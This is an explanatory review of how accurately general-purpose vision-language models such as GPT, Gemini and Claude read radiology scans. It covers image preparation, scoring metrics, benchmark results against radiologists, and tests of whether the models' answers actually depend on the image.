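# How reliably general-purpose vision-language models read radiology scans

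## How a general-purpose model reads a scan and how its readings are scored

Radiologists look for disease in images of the inside of the body. An ordinary X-ray, or radiograph, is a flat shadow image made by sending a beam through the body. Bone looks white and air looks black. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-ray measurements from all around the patient, and a computer turns them into a stack of thin cross-sections, called slices. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces slices, but from radio signals that hydrogen atoms emit in a strong magnetic field. One MRI examination usually contains several stacks with different contrast. A CT or MRI study can contain hundreds of slices. The radiologist scrolls through them and writes a report. Its two main parts are the findings, which describe what the images show, and the impression, which gives the radiologist's judgement of what the findings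 mean.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. General-purpose models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, learned from broad data and power consumer chatbots. A specialised medical model is trained on medical images and reports, usually starting from a general-purpose model. For example, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) describes Google's MedGemma, a version of the general-purpose Gemma 3 with a medical image component.

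Trainees, practising doctors and patients all show scans to general-purpose models, though the evidence on how many do so is thin. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, surveyed ten trainees and radiologists and found widespread use of chatbots for discussing cases and for a first look at difficult studies. They had only anecdotes of patients uploading their scans and sometimes preferring the chatbot's reading to their doctor's. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that the model is not suitable for specialised images like CT scans, and Anthropic's *Vision* guide has a similar warning for CT and MRI. Google, by contrast, promotes Gemini 3 Pro in its announcement as its most capable general model for medical images.

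### From pixels to words

Hospitals store scans in a medical file format called DICOM. Claude and GPT accept ordinary image files such as PNG and JPEG, so somebody has to export the scan first, which discards a good deal of information. A DICOM pixel holds 12 to 16 bits, according to *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for radiology software agents. An ordinary greyscale image holds 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 levels of grey.

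For CT, the exporting software converts the stored numbers to Hounsfield units, a density scale with air at −1000 and water at 0. It then applies a window, which spreads a chosen range of values over the available greys and turns everything below the range black and everything above it white. *RadAgent* (2026), a system for reading chest CT, has a lung window centred on −600 and 1,500 units wide, and an abdominal window centred on 60 and 350 wide. If a liver lesion differs from the healthy liver around it by 20 units, that difference spans about 15 grey levels in the abdominal window but only 3 in the lung window, where the lesion is nearly invisible. A faint lung nodule is lost in the abdominal window instead, because that window starts at −115 and most of the lung lies far below that.

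*MIRROR* (2026) warns that export can also produce photographic negatives, because some X-ray files store brightness in reverse and software may ignore this. The choice of window can matter more than the number of pictures. In *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026), Minoccheri, Wittrup and colleagues put different windows into the red, green and blue channels of one bowel CT image, which worked better than every attempt to add views from other angles.

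For CT and MRI, someone also has to choose which slices the model sees. Many tests supply a single slice that already shows the disease, so the model skips the searching that takes up much of a radiologist's work. Other tests sample slices from the stack. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) took a slice every 5 mm, skipped the first and last tenth of each volume, and sent each slice as a separate request. A nodule 4 mm across can fall between two of these slices. Sampling is common even with specialised models. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) points out that MedGemma 1.5 accepts a sequence of 2D slices, not a true 3D volume. Someone using claude.ai can submit even fewer slices, since it accepts at most 20 images per message.

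Next, the model may resize the image. Anthropic's newer models shrink any image to at most 2,576 pixels on its long side and to a limited total area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps nearly all images at full size by default but rejects very large ones. Google's *Media resolution* page recommends a setting that caps an image at 1,120 tokens, the units in which the model takes in a picture. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how much detail models lose under such rules. They printed short codes on plain grey images of growing size and recorded the smallest text a model could read half the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that text was 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. On photographs with small details, cutting the image into as many as nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 percentage points.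 The study included no scans, so its figures show how resizing can hide detail but don't give an error rate for radiology. The effect should be greatest on radiographs and mammograms, which are large; a CT slice is usually only 512 pixels square, below all these limits. In mammography, lesions often cover less than 5% of the image, and *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) warns that shrinking the picture can erase them.

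A neural network called the vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, each a long list of numbers. One token represents a block of 28 by 28 pixels in Claude and 32 by 32 in GPT-6 Astra. A 512-pixel CT slice therefore becomes a few hundred tokens, and a hairline fracture or the edge of a collapsed lung falls within only a handful of them. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, list splitting the image into tokens as a source of lost detail separate from resizing. They call a third source attention dilution. When they surrounded the same picture with blank space, the small model they examined spread its attention over the blank parts and performed worse.

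Finally the language part of the model writes the answer one piece at a time. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RadSight*, write the process as

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid X, \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, Z, \mathbf{x})$$

where *X* is the image, *Z* its visual tokens, **x** the question and *y_t* the *t*-th word or word fragment of the answer. Each new word depends on the image, the question and every word the model has already written. If the model opens with "the lungs are clear", that phrase becomes part of the evidence for the rest.

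Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that many faint findings are lost when the model puts a vague visual signal into definite words. They compared direct answering with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On average over five medical question sets, all seven models did worse with chain of thought; Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% when answering directly and 67% with chain of thought. Accuracy also fell faster with chain of thought when they blurred the images. Adding an expert-level description of the image raised one model's chain-of-thought score from 66% to 81%. That fits their explanation, though the description may simply have contained the answer.

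### The separate tasks inside "reading a scan"

Reading a scan involves at least five tasks. The model has to recognise the type of scan, detect whether anything is abnormal, locate the abnormality, name the diagnosis, and write a report with findings and an impression. A model's score on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the others.

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. When it is small, the only direct sign on an X-ray may be a thin line, the edge of the lung, with empty black beyond it. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) gave five open models 432 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax and 432 without one. The median outline in the collection covers 0.8% of the image, which at 512 pixels square is less than the area of three 28-pixel blocks.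 Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a specialised model built on it, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, not even the 144 largest. Yet both models recognised all 100 films from another collection as chest X-rays. The models' explanations also read well, but Qwen would describe the sign of a pneumothorax correctly and then deny that it was there.

Resizing did not cause the misses, since Qwen also found 0 of 100 pneumothoraces at the full 1,024 pixels. A simple classifier that Kale and Bajwa trained on the models' internal numbers could identify the pneumothorax cases, so at least some of the signal had survived the encoder and was lost before the answer. Medical training alone does not determine whether a model detects pneumothorax. Lingshu, a specialised model built on the same Qwen base as HuatuoGPT-Vision, detected 86% of the same pneumothoraces, with false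 alarms on 25% of the clear films.

These are small open models, and current commercial models don't typically fail completely. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) asked nine commercial models yes/no questions about colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion, and wrongly reported a lesion on 9% to 31% of the images without one.

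Locating a disease on a scan is a different skill from identifying it. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8-by-8 grid over chest X-rays, told the model which disease was present, and asked for the square where it was most prominent. GPT-5 picked a correct square 49.7% of the time, averaged over nine conditions, compared with 80.1% for radiologists and 11.9% for random choice. On one film with a pneumothorax, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both pointed to the shoulder, even though the question had named the disease.

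Other tests score the box a model draws around a lesion by intersection over union (IoU), the area the model's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 0.438 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.056 on the smallest quarter. Models tended to draw the box around the whole organ.

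Liu and colleagues tested models on increasingly basic tasks to find where failures start. Models that wrote poor CT reports also failed when asked only whether a given disease was present, and when asked only about a lesion's location, size or shape. On these basic attributes, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.5 out of 100 and the best existing medical model scored 40.8. Errors in a report can therefore start with the model misreading basic features of the scan.

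### Counting right and wrong answers

The standard measures are easier to follow with an invented example of 100 scans, 60 abnormal and 40 normal. Model A bases its answers on the scans, while Model B answers "abnormal" every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans called abnormal (true positives) | 36 | 60 |
| Abnormal scans called normal (false negatives) | 24 | 0 |
| Normal scans called abnormal (false positives) | 4 | 40 |
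| Normal scans called normal (true negatives) | 36 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of abnormal scans that the model calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal scans it calls normal. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "abnormal" calls that are correct:

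$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Model B has the higher F1 even though it never uses the scans, because F1 doesn't count true negatives. If a fraction *p* of the scans is abnormal, a model that always answers "abnormal" has precision *p* and sensitivity 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.67 when half the scans are abnormal and 0.89 when four-fifths are. Test sets tend to contain a high proportion of abnormal scans, so a high F1 alone is weak evidence that a model can read them.

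Real models can come close to always answering "yes". Kale and Bajwa tested MedGemma on 432 X-rays with atelectasis (a partly collapsed area of lung) and 432 without, and measured a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 32%. Those figures give an F1 of about 0.72, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time.

Precision also falls when disease is rarer. In the example above, 90% of Model A's "abnormal" calls are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 50 abnormal scans among 1,000, Model A would make 30 correct "abnormal" calls and 95 false ones, a precision of 24%.

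Some studies use the score a model attaches to each answer, such as the probability it gives to "yes". The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Grading answers, reports and agreement

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options contain hints, and blind guessing among four scores 25% on average. Open-ended questions require the model to name the diagnosis unaided, and someone then has to judge its answer. In RadLE, expert graders gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a score of 30% on its 50 cases could mean 15 exact answers or 30 partly correct ones.

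To score whole reports, some researchers use RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for radiologists reviewing each other's work. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that most radiologists should have avoided. An added letter shows whether the error is likely to matter for the patient.

Human grading is slow, so automatic metrics compare the model's report with one a radiologist wrote. The oldest metrics count shared words, which works badly in medicine because "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one word but mean opposite things. RaTEScore compares the medical terms in the two reports. Another approach extracts a list of abnormalities from each report and computes an F1 score for how well the lists match. RadCliQ combines several metrics, with weights fitted to predict how many errors radiologists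 would mark in a chest X-ray report, so a lower score is better.

These metrics can disagree sharply. Among the existing models that Liu and colleagues tested, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest RaTEScore, 46.2, but its F1 for abnormalities in CT reports was 9.4. The specialised HuluMed had a slightly lower RaTEScore and an F1 of 23.9.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of judgements: two radiologists, a radiologist and a model, or one model on two occasions. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

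$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreement and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers each call 10 of 100 scans abnormal, with 5 scans in common. They agree on 90 scans, 5 abnormal and 85 normal. Chance would give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which by the usual convention counts as moderate. For graded scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

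Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the judgements are the same. For example, if two readers each flag a different scan out of 100, they agree on the other 98, but their kappa is −0.01.

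## Diagnostic accuracy compared with radiologists

In published tests, general-purpose models have named the right diagnosis on a scan anywhere from under 10% to over 70% of the time. They did far worse than trainee radiologists in some tests and matched senior radiologists in others. Most of this variation comes from which scans the tests used and what else the models received with them.

### Fifty hard cases

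RadLE, released in September 2025, consists of spot diagnoses, cases in which one image is enough to make a single clear diagnosis. Datta and colleagues collected cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two board-certified radiologists picked 50 complex cases of kinds that both had seen in the previous five years. They left out cases that needed laboratory results, a second type of scan or a long list of possible diagnoses. The set has 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 radiographs. Datta and colleagues keep the cases private, and a reverse image search found no copies in public datasets, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

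Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models read every case without any clinical history. The models read the cases between 4 and 12 August 2025 through their public websites, with reasoning modes switched on. Each model was prompted to give only the single most specific diagnosis, and read the full set three times. The expert graders did not know whose answers they were marking.

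| Reader | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (average of 4) | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees (average of 4) | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the observed score. Every model did significantly worse than the trainees.

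GPT-5 scored almost the same when it reasoned for longer. Datta and colleagues also tested it through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which let them set the reasoning effort. It scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66. With 50 cases, one percentage point is half a mark, the credit for one partly correct answer. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a test this small could have missed a gain of five points, perhaps even ten. The result fits the finding in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that written-out reasoning made models slightly worse on medical image questions.

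The breakdown by type of scan has limited value. GPT-5 scored 45% on MRI, 31% on radiographs and 22% on CT, but there were only 13 MRI cases, and the interval for the MRI score runs from 25% to 67%. The trainees' scores are also inconsistent. They scored 57%, 58% and 53% on the three types of scan, which cannot average to the 45% reported for the whole set.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 20 November 2025) reported a score of 51% for one run through the web interface. Three runs through the API, with the model's high-thinking setting, scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, an average of 57%. Gemini 3 Pro found the swollen appendix and correctly diagnosed acute appendicitis in a case where GPT-5 had gone back and forth between Crohn's disease and intussusception,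 in which one piece of bowel slides inside another. Appendicitis is common, so at least some RadLE cases must be hard because of how the image looks rather than because the disease is rare.

### What 50 cases can establish

For a score *p* on *n* cases, each marked right or wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 30% on 50 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, or slightly less when some answers earn half marks. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

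The main result holds even with a margin of that size. GPT-5's accuracy on cases like these could plausibly be as high as 42% and the radiologists' as low as 75%, which still leaves a gap of more than 30 points. The order of the models is much less certain. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about half a mark apart. GPT-5 led o3 by three and a half marks, but their intervals overlap for more than half their length.

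The evidence that Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees is also weaker than the title of the update suggests. Its 51% accuracy has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true figure could be between 37% and 65%, a range that easily includes the trainees' 45%. The 57% from the API gives a range of 43% to 71%, which also includes 45%. Running the model three times evens out its own variation but doesn't add any cases. Because everyone read the same 50 images, a case-by-case comparison would be more precise, but Datta and colleagues did not report one for Gemini 3 Pro. There were also only four trainees, and another four might well have averaged 40% or 50%. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was probably at or above the trainees' level on these cases and clearly below the radiologists'.

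Confidence intervals account only for chance variation among cases like these. RadLE's cases are deliberately unlike those of a normal working day, because Datta and colleagues wanted studies that separate novices from experts. The trainees' 45% is therefore low partly by design, and a model that beats them on these cases could still do worse than they would on ordinary chest X-rays. The selection may also have helped the radiologists, since both people who chose the cases had recently seen each kind, and the radiologists who took the test presumably had similar experience.

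### Quizzes and board exams

Models do far better on questions written for radiologists' quizzes and exams. Benjamin Hou of the US National Institutes of Health and colleagues tested several models and two senior radiologists on 95 Case of the Day questions from the 2024 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Morton's article *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes their results, which were published in August 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered 59% correctly, and the radiologists scored 58% and 66%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36% and Llama 3.2 90B, Meta's open model, 33%.

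Of 95 questions, o1 answered one more correctly than one radiologist and seven fewer than the other. Neither difference was significant, but 95 questions are too few to support the usual summary that o1 matched the experts. The data are also consistent with a true gap of 15 percentage points or more between o1 and the better radiologist.

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, cite a board exam with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 76.0% and o3 scored 75.0%, while the average human candidate scored 72.9%. In Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models on Japan's national diagnostic radiology exam, scoring far higher than models had in June 2024.

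These are nearly the same models that scored 23% and 29% on RadLE. Easier questions can't fully explain their higher scores on the Case of the Day, because radiologists scored lower there (58% and 66%) than on RadLE (83%). Exam questions suit models better than they suit people, most likely because of the text that comes with the image, any answer options, and possibly similar questions with explanations in the training data.

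### Ordinary hospital scans

Von der Stück and colleagues tested seven systems on ordinary patients with a wide range of diseases, using 60 radiographs, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans from the archive of the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Two radiologists chose the one image from each examination that showed the disease most clearly. Each system answered "What is the most likely diagnosis?" twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint as well. If it listed several diagnoses, only the first counted.

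Over both rounds, Gemini 2.0 was right 29.2% of the time, ChatGPT-4o 23.3% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 19.4%. Google Vision AI scored 15.8% and Perplexity 14.7%. The small open model LLaVA scored 8.1%, and its medical version, LLaVA-Med, 10.6%. The systems did best on CT (20.7%) and worst on MRI (13.9%), whereas GPT-5 did better on MRI than on CT in RadLE. No radiologists took the same test. The correct answers came from the original reports, clinical information and follow-up scans, so a radiologist with one image and no history would have missed some of them. The study appeared in January 2026, but the testing ran from December 2024 to March 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

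*Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026), a larger and more recent test, used 3,646 radiographs from a public collection, 1,817 with a bone tumour and 1,829 without. Between December 2025 and March 2026, five models received each radiograph with the patient's age and sex, and had to determine whether there was a lesion and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant.

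| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Malignant tumours called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 80.3% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 51.3% | 85.1% |

With this many images, the margins of error are small, and GPT-5.2's accuracy has an interval of 79.1% to 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to nearly everything, and its F1 of 0.670 was barely above the 0.665 that a model always answering "yes" would have scored. This also explains its high score on malignant tumours. The reported figures imply that only about one in nine of its "malignant" calls was right, compared with about two in three for GPT-5.2.

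GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models by a wide margin, but it identified only 29% of the malignant tumours as malignant. Its overall accuracy in classifying scans as no lesion, benign or malignant was 75.8%. The errors on malignant tumours barely lowered that figure because those tumours made up only 6% of the set, though for a patient with bone cancer they matter far more than overall accuracy.

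Morton, in *Physicians superior to LLMs in interpreting PET imaging*, reports a February 2026 study by Yoshitaka Toyama and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan. It compared six OpenAI models with four physicians (a nuclear medicine specialist, a surgeon and two radiology residents) at reading positron emission tomography (PET) images. In these scans, the patient receives a radioactive form of sugar, FDG, which collects in tissue that uses a lot of energy, including many tumours. The models and physicians used 120 images of patients with cancer of the oesophagus to judge whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes or spread further. The models' accuracy ranged from 34% to 78%, and the physicians' from 60% to 85%. The physicians were significantly better on chest lymph nodes, abdominal lymph nodes and the overall lymph-node stage.

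GPT-5 was the best of the six models, with 63% accuracy on chest lymph nodes. But a model could score 60% by giving the same answer for every patient if 60% of them had affected nodes there, or if 60% did not.

In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions. For the brain MRI questions, they used each tumour's outline to choose three slices through its centre, so the model didn't have to search for the tumour. GPT-5 still averaged only 44%. On mammograms it scored 52% to 64%, depending on the dataset, while specialised systems exceed 80%. It averaged 95% on text-only questions from the US medical licensing exams, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain its low scores on scans.

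### Teaching cases and routine cases in one test

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues varied both the cases and the input within one study, which gives the clearest view of what changes a model's score. Their benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public online library, and 360 routine cases in Chinese from a hospital in Henan province. Each set has 40 cases from each of the same nine areas of radiology.

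Each model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written what, marked each diagnosis from 0 to 3. The right kind of disease earned 1 point, and a complete diagnosis with its location and cause earned 3. The case score was the best product of mark and rank weight:

$$\text{score} = \max_i \, (w_i \times s_i), \qquad w = 1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.2$$

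A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the right kind of disease in first place scores 1. All ten models averaged below 1.5. These are the scores of the four commercial ones, which date from late 2024 to spring 2025:

| Model | Teaching cases, history only | Teaching cases, history and chosen images | Routine cases, history only | Routine cases, history and chosen images | Routine cases, history and whole scan |
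|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

o3 was well ahead of GPT-4o on the teaching cases but almost level with it on the routine cases, given the same kind of input. The leading open models scored higher on the routine cases. InternVL3-78B, from Shanghai AI Lab, rose from 0.48 on teaching cases to 0.75 on routine ones, nearly closing a gap that had been more than twofold. A ranking based on the teaching cases would have misled a hospital choosing between these models.

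Wu and colleagues offer several explanations. The Eurorad cases have been on the web for years, so the commercial models may have been trained on them, though the study did not directly test whether the models had memorised them. Routine patients often have several diseases at once, or borderline findings. Language could also have mattered, since the InternVL and Qwen models were trained on a lot of Chinese text. To check this, Wu and colleagues machine-translated the Chinese histories into English and ran the models again. All ten scored lower, including the mainly English ones, which counts against the idea that Chinese input had hurt those models' scores. However, the translation may have lost details, which could also have lowered the scores.

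### Why the scores differ so much

Answer options raise a model's score even when it reads the scan no better. Suppose a model can name the diagnosis unaided in 30% of cases, which is GPT-5's score on RadLE. If it guesses at random among four options on the rest, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. On a yes/no question it would score 65%. In practice the gain is often larger, because options also suggest diagnoses the model would not have produced and let it rule some out. This is one reason GPT-5.2's 80% on bone lesions can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 30% on RadLE.

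The clinical history has an effect of similar size. In the Aachen study, adding age, sex and complaint raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%, and Gemini 2.0's accuracy from 22% to 36%. Radiologists use the history too, so including it is realistic, but then the score no longer measures image reading alone. On RadM-Bench's routine cases, the four commercial models given only the history reached 63% to 75% of the score they got with images.

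Tests also differ in how much the model has to search for disease. In RadM-Bench's chosen-image condition, as in RadLE and the Aachen study, the model is given slices that a radiologist picked as informative. For the whole-scan condition, Wu and colleagues turned each CT or MRI series into a short video and supplied all of its frames. All eight models that could take this input scored lower than with the chosen images, by 5% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did no better with the whole scan than with no images. Supplying a fifth of the frames helped some models a little, but eight of the ten still did worse than with the chosen images. Tests that use single decisive images, including most of those above, therefore probably overstate how well the models would read a complete CT or MRI study.

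Case selection has the largest effect on measured accuracy and is the hardest to correct for. A hypothetical model that reads 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones correctly would score 87% on a test set where one case in twenty is hard, but 30% on a set of only hard cases. Each score is correct only for its own mix of cases, so to estimate accuracy in a clinic, researchers would need test cases in the same proportions as the clinic's.

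Cases that are hard for people are not always hard for models. On the teaching cases, o3 scored higher on rare diseases (1.26) than on common ones (1.04), as did every other model that received images. A rare disease in a teaching library usually has its typical appearance, and authors have often written about it at length. Rare diseases made up 46% of RadM-Bench's teaching cases and 9% of its routine cases, so a test with many rare diseases can inflate a model's score even though it would lower a trainee's.

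RadLE results depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26 to 32 points below the radiologists on the first version in November 2025. On the 200 cases of RadLE 2.0 in 2026, its raw accuracy was close to that of a panel of experts, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Both tests used a model with the same name, so most of the change must come from the cases, the panel or how the questions were asked.

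Newer models have scored higher than older ones in some comparisons that used the same questions. On the 95 Case of the Day questions, o1 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 41%. On RadLE, the best score rose from 30% to 51% between August and November 2025. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 10 to 40 points on Florea and colleagues' mammography questions. A study's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its models are, since testing often ends a year before the paper appears. Newer models are also not always better on a given task. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both recent when tested on bone radiographs, did worse overall than the small MedGemma.

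### Results on models from autumn 2026

The newest results come from narrower tasks. Doctors often overlay two scans of the same brain, and the overlay misleads if the scans don't line up. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026) tests whether models can detect this misalignment. On pairs of MRI scans with different contrast, GPT-6 Astra was right 91.3% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 86.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 76.3%. MedGemma 1.5 scored 50%, the same as guessing. After seeing one aligned and one misaligned pair as examples, GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3%. The task involves no diagnosis, but the results show that the strongest current models can see fairly fine spatial differences between scans.

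Accuracy varies more when models detect disease. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) covers models that decide quickly, without long reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.96 for recognising which view a mammogram shows, 0.90 for detecting bleeding on a head CT, 0.76 for chest CT abnormalities and 0.64 for pancreatic cancer (interval 0.58 to 0.71). A radiologist would expect roughly this order, because fresh blood is bright on a head CT, whereas an early pancreatic tumour can look almost the same as the tissue around it.

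In an October test outside radiology, a small specialised system diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than two general-purpose models. The dermatologist Magnus Lynch showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two photographs of each of 200 skin lesions, all with a biopsy result, and asked for one of six diagnoses (Lynch 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*). The two models got 84 and 85 right, about 42%. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on public skin images for about twenty minutes, got 125 right, or 62%. The lesions were difficult, since a doctor had been worried enough to biopsy all of them, including the harmless ones.

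No published study appears to have compared Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with radiologists yet. The latest comparison of radiologists with leading models is RadLE 2.0, which includes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

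## Whether the answer depends on the image

A model asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia may answer "yes" because it detected a white patch in the lung, or because the question mentions a fever and a cough. If the patient has pneumonia, the answer is marked correct either way. Many tests of general-purpose models supply a history or answer options, so their scores don't show how much the image contributed.

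Visual grounding is how much a model's answer depends on what is in the image. Researchers can measure it by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. If the answer is the same for every image, it has no visual grounding, however often it is right. If the answer changes whenever the finding being asked about appears or disappears, and at no other time, it is fully grounded. Real models fall somewhere in between.

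A model takes a text shortcut when it gets the right answer from the question, history or answer options without reading the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts more broadly, as any signal irrelevant to the skill under test that lets a model beat chance without using the image as intended. Whether a signal is a shortcut depends on the question. A chest tube on an X-ray may be what the question is about, or it may reveal that the patient has had a collapsed lung.

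Researchers can expose shortcuts by removing the image, changing the answer options, swapping the image for another patient's, or masking the region that shows the disease.

### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. The questions combine a short case description with pictures from radiology, dermatology, pathology and other fields. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 7,706 questions from six medical question sets, averaging over 13 configurations of open models. o3's scores on Japan's national board exam allow the same comparison for radiology alone.

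| Questions | Model | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM | GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Six medical sets | 13 open configurations | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| Japanese radiology board exam | o3 | 72% | 67% |

A high text-only score shows that a model can answer the questions without the image, but not that it ignored the image when it had one. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray, the text and the image both point to pneumonia, and a model that used both would still be right with only one of them. GPT-5's score on the NEJM questions fell 13 points when the image was removed, so the image made the difference on at least 13% of them, and it may have supported many of the other correct answers.

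GPT-5's score of 37.7% on the 175 questions without images is harder to explain away, because random guessing among the five options would score 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on how common each diagnosis is, on familiar word pairings, or on memory of the questions, many of which are public. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without images because it mostly refused to answer. Refusing is the better behaviour, but it makes a model look far more dependent on the images than one that guesses when they are removed.

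How a model responds to a missing image can distort the test. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three open models that did use real X-rays then said "no" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy on those questions was just the share for which "no" was correct, so it didn't measure how well they read X-rays.

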